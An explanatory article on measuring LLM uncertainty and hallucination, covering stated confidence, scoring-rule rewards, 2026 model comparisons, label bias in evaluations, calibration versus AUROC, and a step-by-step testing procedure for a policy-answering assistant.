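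It is less clear how a model arrives at the confidence it states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) sets out two possibilities. The number may simply reflect the token probabilities behind the answer, or the model may separately evaluate how well the answer fits the question. Kumaran's results are evidence against the first. He concludes that calibrated token probabilities are more closely tied to correctness than stated confidence is, and that stated confidence expresses a readiness to commit to the answer. If so, training that makes a model more decisive could raise its stated confidence without making it right more often.

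### Rewarding accurate confidence

The usual reward for a right answer ignores the stated confidence, so a model loses nothing by always claiming to be certain. Developers can change this by including a scoring rule in the reward. The Brier score, one of the measures that Wang and colleagues report, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

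Here $c_i$ is the confidence in answer *i*, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. A model gets its lowest average score by stating its true chance of being right.

The Brier score alone would be a bad reward, because a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. A reward that avoids this adds a point for each right answer:

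$$R = o - (c - o)^2$$

A model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it claims certainty. When it states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is the square of its chance of being right, so it still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) pursue the same general aim in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a paper on training language models to reason about their uncertainty.

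Training with a scoring rule guarantees calibrated confidence only if the training succeeds, and only on questions like those used in training. Kadavath and colleagues trained models on trivia to predict whether their own answers would be correct. The models could partly predict this for maths and programming too, but they were poorly calibrated there. The contrast between GPQA and HLE shows how much calibration can worsen when questions become harder. For example, a model that is right on 80% of its training questions could learn to state 80% confidence for every answer, and then be badly overconfident on a harder set.

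### Models tested in 2026

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models in August 2026 on 3,000 questions that the models should mostly be unable to answer. A quarter of the questions were about invented things, a quarter about events after the model's training data ended, and a quarter about very obscure facts. The rest came with a document from which the researchers had removed the answer. The models answered without reasoning or search, then stated their confidence in a separate turn.

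The table shows how often a model declined or hedged, how often it gave a false answer without any warning, and the calibration error of its stated confidence in its unhedged answers.

| Model | Declined or hedged | False answer without warning | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 16% | 0.14 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 32% | 0.55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 39% | 0.74 |
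| GPT-4o | 38% | 50% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 63% | 0.37 |

A model that declines to answer more often can still be poorly calibrated. Claude 4.5 Haiku gives the fewest false answers, but it is far too confident in the answers it gives. This fits the concern that after a model learns to decline, its remaining errors are the confident ones, although the test can't establish the cause.

GPT-5.4-mini shows the reverse. It gives unqualified false answers to 63% of the questions, but its accuracy and calibration error imply that its average stated confidence in its unqualified answers is at most 49%. These answers express no doubt, but the model reports some when asked a follow-up question. Gemma 4's average stated confidence could be as high as 83%, even though only about 9% of its unqualified answers are right.

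These rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the questions were chosen to provoke hallucination. Fixed rules assigned the labels, and a check by human coders suggested that the rules exaggerate the differences between models. The calibration error also can't show whether false answers get lower confidence than true ones. When a question is about something invented, or about a document that doesn't contain the answer, every unqualified answer is false, so the calibration error is just the average confidence in those answers.

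Models don't always interpret the confidence question as intended. The prompt instructed them to report 0 if they gave no answer, but the share of refusals followed by a 0 ranged from 7% to 80% across models. After refusing, Claude 5 Sonnet mostly reported values such as 0.95, which Şenol and colleagues plausibly interpret as confidence in the decision to decline. A program that treated these numbers as confidence in an answer would rate the refusals as the model's most reliable claims.

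Outsiders can't run many of the other scores on closed models. Tao and colleagues computed token scores for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Grok 3, but report none for Claude, OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, or DeepSeek, whose service returned no valid probabilities. Without token probabilities, outsiders can't test perplexity, token entropy, claim-conditioned probability, SAR or the usual form of P(True). They can't test attention scores or probes on any closed model.

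The evidence that tuning pushes probabilities to extremes therefore comes mostly from open-weight models. Outsiders could still test equal-weight semantic entropy and other measures of agreement between samples on closed models. Such agreement was best calibrated in the two larger comparisons, but Wang and colleagues and Şenol and colleagues tested only stated confidence on the newer models.

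## How should the link be tested?

To test an uncertainty score, researchers must label each answer as correct or incorrect. Labeling thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most researchers use a program, which mislabels some of them. These errors can hide a real association between uncertainty and hallucination, or make one appear where none exists.

### Label errors

Mistakes that have nothing to do with the uncertainty score can only hide an association. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that such mistakes pull every AUROC towards 0.5. Their formula simplifies to

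$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a + b - 1)\bigl(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr)$$

Here *a* is the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and *b* is the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If both are 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. The factor is the same for every score, so the scores keep the same ranking if there are enough answers.

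Random labeling mistakes lower the measured AUROC more when few answers are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the program mislabels a random 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It then labels 180 answers as wrong, but 90 of these are right, so *b* is only 0.5 and the measured AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.65. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula, AUROC × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*, where *p* is the rate of mislabeling. This formula gives 0.74 here because it agrees with the first formula only when half of the answers are wrong.

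Labeling mistakes distort the result more when they depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score. Suppose a test has 50 short answers and 50 long ones, half of each group is correct, and the uncertainty score is the answer's length. The true AUROC is 0.5, because length is unrelated to correctness here. If the program labels the short answers perfectly but marks every long answer wrong, the measured AUROC rises to 0.83.

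### Length bias in real labels

Some of the most common labels come close to this example. One uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. Researchers usually take the harmonic mean of the two, F1, and count the answer as right if F1 exceeds a threshold such as 0.3.

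If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so its F1 is 0.29 and it counts as wrong. Any answer of six or more words fails against a one-word reference at this threshold. But the incorrect date "1 October 1989" passes easily when the reference is "1 October 1998", because two of the three words match.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores on four question sets with four models of about 7 billion parameters, changing only the label. This changed both the AUROC values and the ranking of the scores. To find out which labels to trust, they collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B, 150 each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. The table shows each label's rank correlation with token count in the main experiments and its agreement with the raters, measured by Cohen's kappa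 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Label | Correlation with token count | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| BERTScore, threshold 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.13–0.16 |
| ROUGE-L recall, full match | 0.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| AlignScore, threshold 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.82–0.87 |
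| Judge model (Qwen2.5-72B) | 0.0 | 0.80–0.85 |

AlignScore and the judge model agreed with a human rater about as well as two raters agreed with each other (0.83 to 0.86). BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, but it was as biased by length as plain word overlap. ROUGE-L recall ignores answer length, so "Canberra or Sydney" gets full marks when the correct answer is "Canberra".

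Sequence probability had an absolute rank correlation of 0.9 with token count, so it gains most from a label that penalises long answers. Trained probes can learn the same length bias. A probe trained on ROUGE-L labels had a correlation of 0.7 with length, while one trained on the judge's labels had none. Token count alone was competitive with the uncertainty scores under the overlap labels, but came last under the judge and AlignScore.

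This is strong evidence against overlap labels for sentence-length answers, but weaker evidence that judge models are reliable in general. The raters were told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so a wrong reference would mislead both them and the judge. The judge also belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues warn that a judge may share other biases with a score, for example if both the judge and the model's stated confidence respond to writing style. They advise checking a judge against people before using it on a new task.

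### How much the choice of label matters

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how the scores of published methods change when an LLM judge replaces ROUGE-L. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three question sets, for prompts without worked examples.

| Score | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
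|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| INSIDE | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

INSIDE beats semantic entropy on both models with ROUGE-L labels, but semantic entropy scores about 0.06 to 0.07 higher with the judge's labels. If the judge's labels are more accurate, a researcher who used only ROUGE-L would recommend the wrong method.

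The paper's headline figure is a fall of "up to 45.9%", for Mistral's perplexity on NQ-Open. The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and the percentage is that difference divided by the lower value. Dividing by the starting value gives 31%. Neither percentage means much because chance is an AUROC of 0.5, but the score lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance. For Llama on TriviaQA, however, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832, so overlap labels can hide an association as well as inflate it.

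Worked examples in the prompt narrowed some of the gaps, probably because the answers' format then matched the references more closely. For Llama, replacing ROUGE-L with the judge lowered effective rank's score by 0.03 with examples and by 0.13 without them.

Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The judge's agreement with them was 0.72, and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. But the researchers had balanced this sample to include cases where the judge and ROUGE-L disagree, so the figures don't show how often either is right on ordinary answers.

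Researchers can also, even by accident, make a method look better than it is by choosing a label that favors it. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each score ranked among the top three in their question-answering tests, first using an average over several judges and then using whichever label favored that score most. The rate rose from 13% to 44% for perplexity, from 13% to 50% for the log-probability of the least likely token, and from 31% to 56% for answer length.

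A single judge is also noisy. Verdicts can change with the prompt, the judge model or simply another run. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that with one judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC can reach 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.08. Many published differences between scores are smaller than that. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC separately for each judge and averaging the results, which reduces the noise but can't remove a mistake that all the judges make. Four varied judges cut the standard deviation roughly in half, as expected for independent errors, and more than about ten add little.

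Some tasks can be graded without a judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with automatic tests, and writing tasks with rules that a program can check. The resulting labels are exact, but broken code and missed word limits are different failures from invented facts, so an uncertainty score that detects those failures may not detect hallucinations.

### Simple baselines

Answer length can help predict hallucinations even when the labels are good. In *The Illusion of Progress*, with labels from the judge and examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. Semantic entropy reached 0.77 and 0.73, and INSIDE 0.75 and 0.69.

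This seems to contradict Santilli and colleagues, who found that length was the weakest predictor when a judge scored the answers. The prompts may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for one complete sentence, while the prompt in *The Illusion of Progress* asked for concise answers, so a long reply may have been a sign that something had gone wrong. That paper's judge also counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal is usually longer than a one-word answer.

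A tester can separate length from uncertainty by comparing answers of similar length. Ansari and Agrahari did this for answers based on passages from HotpotQA and SQuAD, matching faithful and hallucinated answers within groups of similar word count. Classifiers based on length alone then performed close to chance, but perplexity still detected unsupported edits with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91. However, these errors were planted through targeted edits, and a model may assign a lower probability to a planted error than to one it would make itself. In the same study, perplexity did much worse on answers that models had written for RAGTruth, as described earlier.

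The wording of a test set can reveal its labels too. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) got nearly perfect results on widely used benchmarks with a simple comparison of text similarity and no access to the model. They attribute this to the way the benchmarks were built. They then evaluated 22 detection methods with 12 open models on six data sets, and found most established methods near chance once they controlled for these flaws. Only SAPLMA and DRIFT, both trained probes on hidden states, did consistently better. Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed DRIFT themselves, so an independent test of it would be useful.

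### When calibration error misleads

As the six-answer example showed, a score can have a low calibration error without separating right answers from wrong ones. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that this is easy to miss when accuracy is high. A model that is right on 95% of questions and always states 97% confidence has an ECE of only 0.02. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes how to get a perfect ECE by replacing every confidence value with the model's overall accuracy.

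*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the Brier score is harder to game. But the score also looks good when errors are rare. If the model above always states 95% confidence, its Brier score is 0.048, close to the ideal of zero. A tester should therefore report how much a model's score improves on the score of this constant forecast.

The same problem affects attempts to repair uncertainty scores. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, propose Truth AnChoring, which trains a small neural network *m* to convert a raw score *S* into a probability that the answer is right. The main part of its training objective is

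$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[o_i \log m(S_i) + (1-o_i)\log(1-m(S_i))\bigr]$$

where $o_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A second term rewards the network for ranking right answers above wrong ones. Srey and colleagues tested ten scores on models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. For Ministral-3-8B, the average ECE fell by 0.17 to 0.27 across three question sets, but the average AUROC rose by only 0.03 to 0.05. Individual cases show why the two measures can move so differently:

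| Model and score | Questions | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, stated confidence | SciQ | 0.581 → 0.003 | 0.695 → 0.695 |
| Qwen3-4B, semantic entropy | PopQA | 0.802 → 0.042 | 0.368 → 0.422 |
| Gemma-2-9B, change between layers | PopQA | 0.444 → 0.060 | 0.185 → 0.815 |
| Ministral-3-8B, semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.476 → 0.099 | 0.554 → 0.747 |

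Stated confidence became almost perfectly calibrated without getting any better at finding errors. Qwen's semantic entropy also looks well calibrated after the repair, yet it still ranks answers worse than chance. Gemma's large apparent improvement is no more than reversing the original score would achieve, since that gives exactly the same AUROC of 0.815. The network learned from the labels which direction to read the score. The last gain is larger than a reversal could produce, so the network must have found a more complicated pattern, which may not hold for other questions.

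Srey and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such repair can achieve. If *I* is the mutual information between the score and correctness, and *p* is the share of right answers, then

$$\Bigl|\text{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigr| \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2p(1-p)}}$$

If half of the answers are right and the mutual information between the uncertainty score and correctness is 0.005 nats, the score's AUROC must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Converting the score can't add information about correctness, so the same limits apply to the converted score.

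Calibration and AUROC diverge further when the training labels are poor. When Srey and colleagues corrupted half of the SciQ training labels, the average ECE still fell by 0.22, nearly as much as with clean labels, but the AUROC fell by 0.15. With only eight labelled TriviaQA answers, ECE improved by 0.12 and AUROC fell by 0.07. A network trained on SciQ improved calibration on PopQA but lowered the AUROC there by 0.06. Srey and colleagues advise against using the method for open-ended tasks with no clear right answer, because it could make subjective output look certain.

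Adding a different kind of score can help where converting one score doesn't. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* put 19 scores on a common scale using 100 labelled examples and averaged them. For GPT-4o-mini, the average reached a PRR of 0.83 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.77 for the best single score. On GSM8K maths problems, the average did slightly worse than the best single score, at 0.67 compared with 0.69.

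### Thresholds and changed conditions

AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a working system has to use a single threshold. The same study tested how well a threshold chosen on one set of questions works on another. For each target recall, such as catching 80% of wrong answers, the researchers found the threshold that met the target on 500 labelled questions and applied it to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The table gives the average gap between target and actual recall for Llama-3-8B, by where the threshold came from.

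| Score | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| Degree score | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| INSIDE | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

With a gap of 0.255 between the target and actual share of errors caught, a developer who aims to catch 80% of wrong answers might catch only about 55%. The system can also catch more errors than intended, but it then usually raises more false alarms. Thresholds on stated confidence miss the target even on the same kind of question used to set them, perhaps because models give only a few distinct confidence values and no threshold between them matches the target.

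Changes to the prompt usually matter less. Adding earlier chat messages or typing errors hardly affected most scores, but an instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation lowered the PRR of many, especially those based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Scores based on agreement between samples were less affected. Developers often write such instructions to make an assistant sound helpful, so they should repeat the test after changing the prompt.

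### What a flag means

Even a stable threshold gives flags whose meaning depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose a detector catches 60% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 30% of supported ones. If π is the share of all answers that are hallucinated, then

$$P(\text{hallucinated} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.6\,\pi}{0.6\,\pi + 0.3\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies the same detector to two sets of 1,000 answers.

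| | 100 hallucinated | 500 hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers | 330 | 450 |
| Hallucinated among the flagged | 60 (18%) | 300 (67%) |
| Unflagged answers | 670 | 550 |
| Hallucinated among the unflagged | 40 (6%) | 200 (36%) |

In the first set, more than four out of five flags are false alarms, and a person would have to check 330 flagged answers to find 60 hallucinations. In the second set, most flags are right, but more than a third of the unflagged answers are hallucinated. The same detector, used as a yes-or-no test, has an AUROC of 0.65 on both sets.

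Models often make errors far more frequently on benchmarks than in ordinary use. If 900 of 1,000 answers were hallucinated, 95% of the answers this detector flagged would be hallucinations, but a developer can't expect the same precision when using it on an assistant that is usually right.

### A testing procedure

Suppose a company wants to attach an uncertainty score to an assistant that answers staff questions from its policy documents. The following steps would avoid the main errors described above.

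1. Define the hallucination that matters. Here it is any statement that the supplied documents don't support, even if it's true. An outdated rule copied faithfully from a document doesn't count, so the company needs a separate check for outdated documents.

2. Label a random sample of the assistant's own answers by hand. Two people should label each answer without seeing its score. The number of hallucinations in the sample largely determines how precise the result will be. With 30 hallucinated and 270 supported answers, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.70 at about ±0.11. With 300 of each, it is ±0.04. If judge models label further answers, the company should compare them with the human labels separately for short and long answers.

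3. Compute token count and sequence probability for the same answers. If the new score is no better than these, there is little reason to pay for ten extra samples per question. The comparison should also cover groups of answers with similar lengths, because token count did as well as the best uncertainty scores on RAGTruth.

4. Report the results by type of error. Contradictions, unsupported additions and repeated errors each need their own AUROC, always against fully supported answers. To identify repeated errors, the company should draw a separate set of samples from those used to compute the score. Otherwise, the definition of the group partly determines the result.

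5. Keep expressed uncertainty separate. The company should report how often the assistant declines or hedges, then test the score on the remaining answers. Suppose 60 of 100 supposed hallucinations are refusals that all score higher than every supported answer, and the score is no better than chance on the other 40. The combined AUROC is 0.80, although the score can't detect a single kind of false statement.

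6. Choose the threshold on one part of the labelled data and test it on another. The report should give the share of hallucinations caught, the share of supported answers flagged, and the numbers a reviewer would see at the assistant's actual error rate. A new model, prompt or document collection calls for a new labelled sample, since any of these can move the scores without changing how often the answers are right.
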